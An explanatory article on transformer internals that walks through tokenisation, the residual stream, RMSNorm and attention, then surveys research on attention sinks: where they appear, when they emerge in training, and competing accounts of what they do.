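# Unexplained regularities inside transformers and what they show about how well models are understood

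## How a transformer processes text, and what it means to explain a part of it

A transformer is a type of neural network that represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers and updates those lists in many successive steps. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, so they "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Training sets the weights, the model's billions of adjustable numbers, and engineers cannot say in advance what computations the finished model will perform.

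Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies those computations, have found several features of trained transformers that nobody designed. For example, punctuation marks can take most of a model's attention, and single numbers inside a model can be thousands of times larger than their neighbours. The same features recur in models from different companies, and deleting some of them wrecks the model. Whether anyone has explained them depends on what counts as an explanation, which is hard to discuss without knowing roughly how a transformer works.

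### From a sentence to a table of numbers

The example here is the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold", which *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses to test about eighteen models. The model here is Llama 2 7B, which Meta released for anyone to download. It has the same basic dimensions as the smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023): about 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and 4,096 numbers for each piece of text.

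A tokeniser first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. Llama's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, so that common words end up whole and rare ones in fragments. The sample sentence becomes seven tokens: "Summer", "is", "warm", the full stop, "Winter", "is" and "cold". Software usually adds a beginning-of-sequence marker at the front, which makes eight. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so it can contain entries that hardly ever appear in the training text.

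An embedding table then gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers. The two occurrences of "is" start with identical vectors because Llama accounts for word order only later, inside the attention heads. The sentence is now a table of 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each column is a coordinate, or dimension, and each entry is an activation.

### The residual stream and normalisation

From here on the model only adds. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, 64 blocks in all, and every block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, lightly simplified, the update for one token is

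$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)),$$

where $h_i$ is the token's vector before block $i$ and $F_i$ is what the block computes. This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one block writes stays there until a later block cancels it.

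Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the stream has no privileged coordinates. One could rotate the whole 4,096-dimensional space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave identically. In theory, then, coordinate 1,415 is no more special than any other, so it is odd that particular coordinates stand out in trained models.

RMSNorm is the normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard length. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it as a cheaper version of an earlier method that also subtracts the mean:

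$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}\; g_j .$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $g_j$ is a learned scale factor for coordinate $j$. Multiplying the input by ten leaves the output unchanged, because the denominator also grows tenfold. More important for what follows, one very large entry shrinks the others. With all scale factors at 1, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is unchanged, but (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), because the output's length is fixed and the large entry accounts for nearly all of it.

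The original transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition. Llama and most current models use the pre-norm design, which normalises only the copy that a block takes as input. The stream keeps accumulating block outputs, and the design doesn't limit how large its entries can get.

### Attention heads

An attention head lets each token take in a weighted mix of information from itself and earlier tokens. From the normalised vector $\tilde h_t$ of token $t$ the head computes three shorter vectors, of 128 numbers each in Llama 2 7B:

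$$q_t = W_Q \tilde h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K \tilde h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V \tilde h_t .$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The match between the query of token $t$ and the key of token $j$ gives a score, $s_{t,j} = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{128}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{s_{t,m}}} \quad (j \le t).$$

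The head then adds $W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j} v_j$ to the residual stream of token $t$. Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ depend on word order. At the second "is", where the model has to predict "cold", a head that gives a large weight to "Winter" would add information about winter to that token's residual stream.

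The condition $j \le t$ is the causal mask. It hides later tokens so that the model can't copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. If that token is the beginning-of-sequence marker, its vector at any given layer is the same in every text.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. At the first "is", the head has three tokens to weigh: the marker, "Summer" and "is". If all three scores are 0, or all three are −10, each token gets a third of the weight. If one score leads the other two by 3, its token gets 91 per cent. The weights must sum to one, so they can't all be near zero. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers* that this holds even when no available token is relevant. A head can still add almost nothing,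 known as a no-op, if most of the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues observed that separate matrices determine which tokens a head draws from and what it carries over. A large attention weight is therefore poor evidence of a large transfer of information.

### The feed-forward block and the output

A feed-forward block works on each token separately. Llama's version is

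$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is close to $x$ for large positive $x$ and close to zero for large negative $x$. The first two matrices expand the 4,096 numbers to about 11,000 and the third compresses them again. Because the block multiplies two readings of the same vector, its output can grow with the square of its input, so a single block can produce a very large number in one go. Broadly, attention moves information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks transform it and, according to work that Barez and colleagues survey, retrieve much of the model's factual knowledge.

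After the last block, the model normalises each vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. A final softmax converts the scores to probabilities. A well-trained model should give a full stop substantial probability after "cold". Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, over trillions of tokens in Llama's case. The training objective has no term for attention patterns or the size of activations.

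### Perplexity and ablation

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. The computer-science site Baeldung calls this a weighted branching factor. Llama 2 7B scores 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Because perplexity averages over every token, a fault that appears only on rare inputs barely changes it.

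Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on some other input. The choice of replacement can determine the result. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, overwrote four unusually large activations in Llama 2 7B. Setting them to zero made the model collapse, but setting each to its average left perplexity on WikiText unchanged at 5.47. The model evidently relies on these activations having roughly their usual size, and hardly at all on how they vary from text to text. A replacement value can also disrupt the model by giving later components inputs unlike any they received in training, a problem that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls spoofing.

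Ablation can also mean training a new model with a changed design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-weight models from scratch, each with one design choice altered, and compared their perplexities. This tests whether a model can do without a part it never had, whereas overwriting a part of a finished model tests whether the model has come to depend on it. For the anomalies, the two tests often give different results.

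### Four anomalies and four questions

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens, regardless of its meaning. Su and colleagues reviewed more than 210 related studies. A massive activation is a number in the residual stream, at one token and one coordinate, that is about a thousand or more times the median size. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose value is unusually large for many or all tokens. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes the model behave abnormally, usually because it almost never appeared in training.

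People who call these things unexplained may have any of four questions in mind.

*Where does it appear?* Answering this takes careful observation and can already rule out some explanations. In Llama 2 7B, the sample sentence without its opening marker has massive activations at "Summer" and at the full stop. In *House of Cards* (2024), putting the marker in front gives the marker massive activations and removes them from "Summer", while the full stop keeps its own. The marker gets none when it is placed later, after the full stop. So the massive activations at "Summer" and at the marker depend on coming first, not on the token itself.

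*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines mechanistic explanation as identifying the components that produce a phenomenon, their causal interactions and their organisation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that such an explanation should be falsifiable. Barez and colleagues warn that these explanations are often incomplete in practice, because finding one causal pathway does not show that there are no others.

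Someone can know every step by which a finished model generates a massive activation and still not know why training produced it. In a position paper subtitled *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most mechanistic interpretability research describes what a model computes but not why those computations developed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this difference to the one between anatomy and embryology.

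Researchers usually use ablation to test what a part does for the model, but it is easy to conclude too much from the results. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used an automated method to pick out the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, in five models. Zeroing a task's own set generally hurt performance more than zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up. But on average, it lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the sets picked out for other tasks. With a second selection method, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of these components mattered for addition, say, because they mattered for nearly everything, so showing that a part is important does not show what it does.

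Biologists have long distinguished between how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out these four questions, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends them to people who study neural networks. The analogy with biology is limited because training lowers the total prediction error without checking whether each internal feature is useful, so a by-product that adds little error can survive indefinitely.

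The attention sink on the opening marker shows that answering one question about a regularity can leave the others open. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, found that in a typical prompt almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger relative of the example model, goes to that marker. This measurement locates the attention but does not identify the components responsible or the pressure in training that led to them. Barbero and colleagues reasoned that because sinks are widespread and arise from training alone, "they must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". This inference from location to function does not follow, since a by-product of a shared design would be just as widespread. The claim therefore depends on the theory and experiments they went on to offer in support of a particular function.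 Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, trained models with gated attention, in which a learned, input-dependent factor can switch a head off, and sinks almost disappeared with little change in perplexity. This does not show that sinks are useless in the models that have them, because the gate may perform the same function.

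## Attention sinks: what they are and where they appear

Researchers came across attention sinks while trying to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text. The obvious way to limit its size is window attention, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this works only until the first few tokens drop out of the cache.

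### The sliding-window experiments

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. For most of the book, those four tokens were tens of thousands of tokens back, so their meaning could hardly help to predict the next word. When the researchers replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in the opening positions, but it hardly mattered which ones.

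The collapse happens because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one. In most layers of Llama 2 7B, the 4,096th token of a text typically gives more than half of its attention to the first token. If a head gives the first token 60 per cent and that token is removed, each of the other weights grows by a factor of 2.5. If the first token's value vector was close to zero, the head's output grows by the same factor, and something similar happens in most heads at once.

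The damage varied widely between models. The table shows perplexity on a set of long books for different numbers of opening tokens kept in the cache.

| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues concluded that four initial tokens are enough but that one or two usually aren't. Their figures support this only for Llama 2 7B; in the other three models, one token was enough. They attributed the need for several to the lack of a consistent first token in training. Llama 2's developers added an opening marker to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so the first token of each chunk was more or less random.

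To test this, they trained models with 160 million weights from scratch, including one with a learned placeholder token at the start of every training sample. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.49 with one opening token kept and 18.05 with two. The placeholder model reached 18.01 with the placeholder alone, and did about as well as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks. It also depended far more on that token. Without any opening tokens, its perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model.

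This finding led to StreamingLLM, a method that keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones in the cache. It held perplexity steady over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at each step. The models still could not use text outside the cache, and accuracy fell to zero when the answer to a question lay further back.

### How much attention makes a sink

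Xiao and colleagues identified sinks by looking at pictures of attention weights. The measure that many later papers use comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For one head and a text of $T$ tokens, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and from every later token:

$$\bar\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{T}\alpha_{t,k}.$$

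The head has a sink at token $k$ if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The sink ratio, $\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon}$, is the share of all heads in the model that have a sink at token $k$. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. They said there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and they wanted one that was strict but not very sensitive to the length of the text.

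Take a head that reads four tokens, the third of them a comma. Each row holds the attention weights of one token:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averages for the four tokens are 0.70, 0.13, 0.35 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.3, the first token and the comma are sinks. At 0.4 only the first token is, and at 0.75 the head has no sink.

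Su and colleagues, in their survey of the field, add up each column instead of averaging it, and call a token a sink if its total exceeds the mean total by some large factor. The totals here are 2.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, so the comma, a sink on the first definition, is now below average because only two tokens could attend to it. They give 1,000 as an example of the factor. Every row sums to 1, so the mean total is always 1 and no total can exceed the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink, and none of the sinks that Gu and colleagues counted at 64 tokens would qualify.

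Text length also affects the averages. If a head spread its attention evenly, the first token would still average 0.52 in a text of four tokens and 0.07 in a text of 64, so sink ratios are comparable only at a fixed length. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, reduce the problem by leaving out attention from the first 16 tokens. They count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. They tried 24 combinations of thresholds and starting points. The median layer was always 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Qwen3-8B. For GLM-Z1-32B it ranged from 6 to 11, so where that model's sink begins depends partly on the threshold chosen.

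Sinks can also be measured without a threshold. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) uses "sink mass", the average attention on the first token across all heads, layers and later tokens. The example head scores 0.60. The drawback is that a sink mass of 0.5 could mean either that every head gives the first token half its attention or that half the heads give it all of theirs.

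An attention sink is usually defined as a token that receives high attention and carries little information, and Su and colleagues require both. Information is harder to measure than attention, and whether punctuation carries little of it is open to dispute. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), punctuation marks often gather information from the words before them, so a head that attends to a full stop may be reading a summary of the sentence.

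### Where sinks occur

By Gu and colleagues' measure, 77 per cent of heads in GPT2-XL have a sink at the first token, 92 per cent in Llama 2 7B, 97 per cent in Mistral-7B and 99 per cent in Llama 3 8B. The type of text makes almost no difference, and even sequences of random tokens gave 70 to 91 per cent in these four models. Sinks also appear in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million weights, and in Jamba, a hybrid in which only 4 of 32 layers use attention. Further training to follow instructions hardly changed the percentage in the Llama models but lowered Mistral's to 88 per cent.

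The sink can disappear when the input is one token repeated. When Gu and colleagues repeated a single token 64 times, the sink ratio fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. They proved that without position information in the embeddings, identical tokens have identical vectors at every layer, so nothing distinguishes the first token. GPT2-XL adds a learned position vector to each embedding, and its ratio stayed at 62 per cent.

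Sinks also form away from the start of a text, often at full stops, line breaks and other delimiters. Researchers noticed the pattern in BERT, an older model without a causal mask, years before it had a name. Su and colleagues report that BERT's early heads attend to the marker that opens the input, its middle heads to the separator between segments, and its late heads to full stops and commas, often with more than half of their attention. Xiao and colleagues argued that the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. In BERT every token can attend to every other, so that alone doesn't explain why the separator becomes a sink. Like Llama's opening marker, though, the separator appears in nearly every input.

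Vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, also have attention sinks. These tend to fall on background patches, on the token that summarises the image for classification and, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes, on extra "register" tokens that designers added to absorb the attention. Sinks vary more among vision-language models, which pass image patches to a language model alongside the text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares ten of these models. In seven, sinks among the patches receive between a quarter and four fifths of the attention that falls within the image; in the other three, they receive at most 12 per cent. The difference depends largely on the language model inside each one.

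Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, have another kind of attention sink. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fed such chains to 11 families of models and looked for tokens whose vectors came to point in almost the same direction as the first token's. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text behaved normally until layer 22 and then became sinks. These secondary sinks draw less attention than the first token, last for 2 to 22 layers, and appear at the depth where the first token's share of attention is lowest.

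Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, because the sinks became stronger when Qwen2 models received extra training on mathematics. The evidence for this is thin. The model families in which they found secondary sinks are all versions of Alibaba's Qwen or derived from it, and do not include Mathstral, a mathematics model from another company. The effect may have as much to do with how Alibaba builds its models as with reasoning.

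In mixture-of-experts models, each layer holds many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Su and colleagues report that the attention sinks in Qwen3-30B-A3B depend on only a handful of experts, and that removing three of the model's 6,144 breaks it.

Recent models also differ in how sinks develop from layer to layer. Yang and Song found that Llama 3.1 8B has a sink from the first layer they measured. Qwen3-8B forms one at layer 7 for most prompts and at layer 3 for some. In Qwen3.6-27B, sinks can appear, vanish and return.

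### When sinks emerge in training

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, each with about 60 million non-embedding weights, on 5 billion tokens. In the standard run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and kept spreading. The final sink ratio was 18 per cent, far below that of released models. The team then changed one setting at a time.

Some optimiser settings affect how many heads develop a sink. Batch size made no clear difference. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, raised the share of heads with a sink from 15 per cent with no penalty to 41 per cent at a strength of 0.5. At much higher strengths the model learned badly and the sinks disappeared. Lower learning rates gave fewer sinks, even with proportionally longer training. The model trained at the lowest rate, for 80,000 steps, had sinks in only 6 per cent of its heads, yet it predicted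 text better than the standard model. Gu and colleagues summarise their results as showing that sinks emerge once a model has trained effectively, but this run shows that a model can train more effectively and have fewer of them.

The amount of data also matters. When models were trained for the same number of steps on only 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, the ratio stayed below 1 per cent. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of data and not to overfitting, but these models also overfitted early, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

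Changes to the training text can strengthen or move the sink. When every training sample began with the same token, the sink ratio at the first position rose to 74 per cent, which fits Xiao and colleagues' result with the placeholder. Putting the fixed token in second or third place moved the sink to that position, with ratios of 69 and 70 per cent, and left no sink at the first. Filling the first two positions with random tokens moved most of the sink to the second.

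The loss function has a similar effect. In standard training, the model never predicts the first token, since nothing comes before it. When Gu and colleagues exempted the first five tokens from prediction and let them attend to one another, the sink settled on one of those five, but not always the first. When they restricted each token's attention to a sliding window during training, the sink stayed on the true first token of the text, and it didn't form if the window was small enough. Sinks formed with all six position encoding schemes they tried, including one with no position encoding.

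However, results from small models, including the exact percentages, may not hold at other sizes. Gated attention nearly removes sinks in models with billions of weights, but Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce that effect in models with about a million. Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 45 per cent in a billion-weight model with ordinary softmax attention, compared with 18 per cent in their standard small model.

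### From using sinks to removing them

Su and colleagues' survey sorts the literature into three overlapping waves. From 2023, engineers mostly used sinks or worked around them. Besides StreamingLLM, they built methods that store most of the cache at very low precision but keep the sink tokens exact. Other methods shift attention in vision-language models from background patches to the objects in the picture. Many of these methods assume sinks stay at the start of the text. A cache that protects only the first few tokens would discard a secondary sink at position 1,120 like any other old token.

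From 2024, more researchers asked why sinks exist, and from 2025 more tried to train models without them. Rizwan and colleagues describe a prominent 2025 experiment in which gated attention cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent in a model with 15 billion weights. Developers soon adopted such measures. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, which uses gates; GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash, which give heads a learned term that absorbs spare attention; and LongCat-Flash, whose developers penalised sinks during training.

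These measures do not always replace the old sink completely. DeepSeek-V4 has a built-in sink parameter, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, its first token can still receive substantial attention. The total attention a head in that model leaves idle is therefore the sum of the attention to the sink parameter and to the first token.

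## What attention sinks do: the competing explanations

Suppose an attention head looks for an opening bracket and the text has none. The token doing the looking has three ordinary tokens to weigh, each with a score of −1. Softmax gives each a third of the weight, so the head adds the average of three irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. Now put a sink in front of them with a score of 4. Its weight is

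$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+3e^{-1}} = \frac{54.6}{54.6+1.1} \approx 0.98,$$

and the other three get 0.7 per cent each. If ordinary value vectors have length 10 and the sink's is close to zero, the head's output shrinks from a length of up to 10 to at most 0.2.

The near-zero value is an assumption, and an attention map gives no evidence for it. The output at token $t$ splits into two parts,

$$o_t = \alpha_{t,s}\,v_s + \sum_{j\neq s}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j ,$$

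where $s$ is the sink. A map of attention weights shows $\alpha_{t,s}$ but not $v_s$, and researchers who explain what sinks do mostly disagree about $v_s$.

| Account | The sink's value vector | What the other tokens receive |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Close to zero | Almost nothing |
| Protection against over-mixing | Small, or at least the same for all of them | Less of one another's information |
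| Implicit bias | Sizeable and the same in every text | A constant |
| Broadcast | Sizeable and dependent on the text | Shared information about the text |
| Catch, tag, release | Sizeable and different for each sink | A mark of the sink they attended to |

The 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B need not all use their sinks in the same way, so more than one explanation could be correct for the same model.

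### Switching a head off

According to the no-op account, many heads are specialised and have nothing useful to add at most tokens. Irrelevant additions make predictions worse, so training should favour heads that can send unwanted attention somewhere harmless. The first token suits this purpose because every later token can attend to it and, if it is an opening marker, it has no content of its own to add.

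Some heads do behave like switches. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces two examples from earlier work. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Guo and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama 2 7B whose attention varies on computer code from GitHub but concentrates on the first token on text from Wikipedia. These are only two heads, though, and their outputs would still have to be checked to confirm that they are small when the heads attend to the sink.

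OpenAI built the switch directly into its open gpt-oss models. As MIT HAN Lab, the group behind StreamingLLM, describes it, each head has one extra trainable number in its softmax. Call it $b$:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le t}e^{s_{t,m}}} .$$

With $b=4$ and three scores of −1, the three weights add up to only 0.02, and the rest does not have to go to any token. This is equivalent to adding a sink whose value is exactly zero and whose score never changes. DeepSeek-V4's first token can remain a sink even though the model has such a parameter. If the first token only switched heads off, the parameter should make a sink there mostly unnecessary. Either the first token has some other use, or a fixed $b$ controls heads less precisely than a real token, whose score can vary with the query.

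Older evidence shows that models depend on their attention sinks. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, decomposed the vector space of pretrained models according to their embedding matrices and suppressed sizeable parts of it, choosing different parts at different layers. The models still predicted text well as long as this left the attention sinks intact. The result fits every account in the table, so it doesn't settle what models need the sinks for.

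### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo proves that for one simple task, a head with softmax attention must have a sink. The task imitates the apostrophe head. Each text begins with an opening marker and contains exactly one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. For example, if the marker is followed by tokens with contents 2 and 6 and then a trigger with content 4, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 4.

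In the formal version each token is a vector of at least five numbers. The first three say whether the token is the marker, the trigger or neither, and the rest hold random content, except that the marker's content is zero. The error of a model is its largest error at any position of any possible text. Write $j$ for the trigger's position and $\alpha_{i,1}$ for the attention that token $i$ gives the marker. Ran-Milo proves that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta$ such that every one-layer softmax model with error below $\eta$ satisfies

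$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In other words, as the model approaches perfection, every token other than the trigger must give nearly all its attention to the marker.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a nearly perfect model gives some content token a noticeable share of attention at a position where the output should be zero. Then that token's value vector must be close to zero. (Other tokens' values could conceivably cancel it out, but Ran-Milo excludes this by looking at short texts, where there is too little to cancel it with.) The head computes a token's value in the same way wherever the token appears, so the value is also close to zero when a trigger comes next. If two such tokens have clearly different contents and the same trigger follows each, the correct averages differ. But both tokens add almost nothing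 to the output, so the model's outputs for the two texts can differ noticeably only in how much of the trigger's own value they include. That moves the output along a single fixed direction, so the model gets at least one of the two texts wrong.

The guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers. When the trigger is in third position or later, a nearly perfect model must, with high probability, have at least one layer in which at least one token other than the marker or the trigger gives nearly all its attention to the marker.

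A third theorem identifies softmax as the cause. ReLU attention replaces each negative score with zero and divides by the number of tokens so far, not counting the marker:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\,s_{i,j})}{\max(i-1,\,1)} .$$

With ReLU attention, the weights don't have to sum to one. Suppose the score is 1 when the attending token is the trigger and the other token is anything but the marker, and 0 otherwise. Then the output is the exact average at the trigger and exactly zero at every other token, with no attention on the marker. Ran-Milo also trained small models on the task. At non-trigger positions, one-layer softmax models put almost all their attention on the marker, while ReLU models put almost none there, and both kinds solved the task. Models with two layers of two heads each showed the same contrast.

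The necessity theorems extend to other kinds of attention as long as the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token never increases another token's weight. The extra number in gpt-oss breaks the first condition because it lets all the weights be close to zero. Ran-Milo explicitly does not claim that sinks are unavoidable in every architecture and mentions gated attention as an exception.

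These theorems are far from explaining the sinks in language models. The theoretical models are stacks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks, normalisation or a residual stream. The theorems assume a marker without content, so they don't explain sinks at full stops or image patches. They also show only one sink at one token in one layer, whereas language models have sinks in most of their heads.

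A more serious limitation is that the theorems cover only one head per layer. Two heads can easily solve the task without a sink at the non-trigger positions. At those positions, both heads ignore the marker and average the other tokens, and the second head subtracts what the first adds, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head attends to the marker instead, whose value is zero, so only the first head's average remains. Ran-Milo's trained two-head models nevertheless developed sinks. So when softmax heads work together, training tends to produce sinks even though the task doesn't require them, and the theorems don't explain why.

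### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues argue that having many inactive heads limits how much information mixes between tokens across the whole network. Every attention layer mixes information this way, and repeated mixing tends to make the tokens' vectors more alike, until the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. Theorists had already studied versions of this problem under the names rank collapse and over-smoothing. Deep models with long contexts would otherwise do the most mixing, so they should need the most inactive heads.

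A toy calculation that ignores everything except mixing shows why depth matters. If each layer reduces the difference between two tokens' vectors by 10 per cent, 3 per cent of the difference is left after 32 layers, and less than two millionths is left after 126 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 405B. If sinks lower the reduction to 1 per cent per layer, 72 per cent is left after 32 layers and 28 per cent after 126.

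The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt and measured how much the vectors of the other tokens changed from layer to layer, with and without the opening marker. The change spread less when the marker was present. They also found that small models trained on longer contexts developed stronger sinks, as the account predicts. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that no sink forms when training restricts attention to a small enough window.

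As with other ablations, removing the marker in the Gemma experiment may have damaged the model in ways that have little to do with mixing. Also, if sinks switch heads off, they necessarily reduce mixing. The experiment confirms this effect, but it can't show that training produced sinks because of it. The evidence from context length is better on this point, although longer contexts also give each head more irrelevant tokens to avoid, which is a reason for sinks under the no-op account too.

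A sink can keep tokens distinct even if its value isn't small. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, by Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, points out that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged. For example, adding 100 to both 1 and 3 still leaves them 2 apart. But the next block normalises its input, which shrinks the differences if the shared vector is very large. A sink with a sizeable value could therefore protect tokens from over-mixing, up to a point, while also contributing to their representations.

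### A constant for every token

An attention sink could give heads a constant to add to their output. Many layers in neural networks add a learned vector, called a bias, whatever the input, but Llama's attention heads have none. The opening marker's vector at a given layer is the same in every text, so its value vector, $v_1$, is too. A head that always puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the marker therefore always adds about $0.6\,v_1$ to its output, which acts as a bias.

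The first version of *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) traces this account to Sun, Chen and colleagues and to Gu and colleagues, whose experiments indicated that explicit biases in the attention layers weaken the sinks. This fits the account, but an explicit bias can also give spare attention a new place to go. A head given an artificial key with its own value vector can use the pair as a source of a constant or as an off switch. To separate the two uses, one has to fix the added value at zero, which leaves the switch but removes the constant. The extra number in gpt-oss does this, so it would not help a model that needed a constant from its sink.

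Zhang and colleagues object that sinks at later tokens can't act as a fixed bias because they depend on the text. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found weaken this objection, because their vectors point in almost the same direction as the first token's. After normalisation, they should have nearly the same values as the first token, so a head could get nearly the same constant from any of these sinks.

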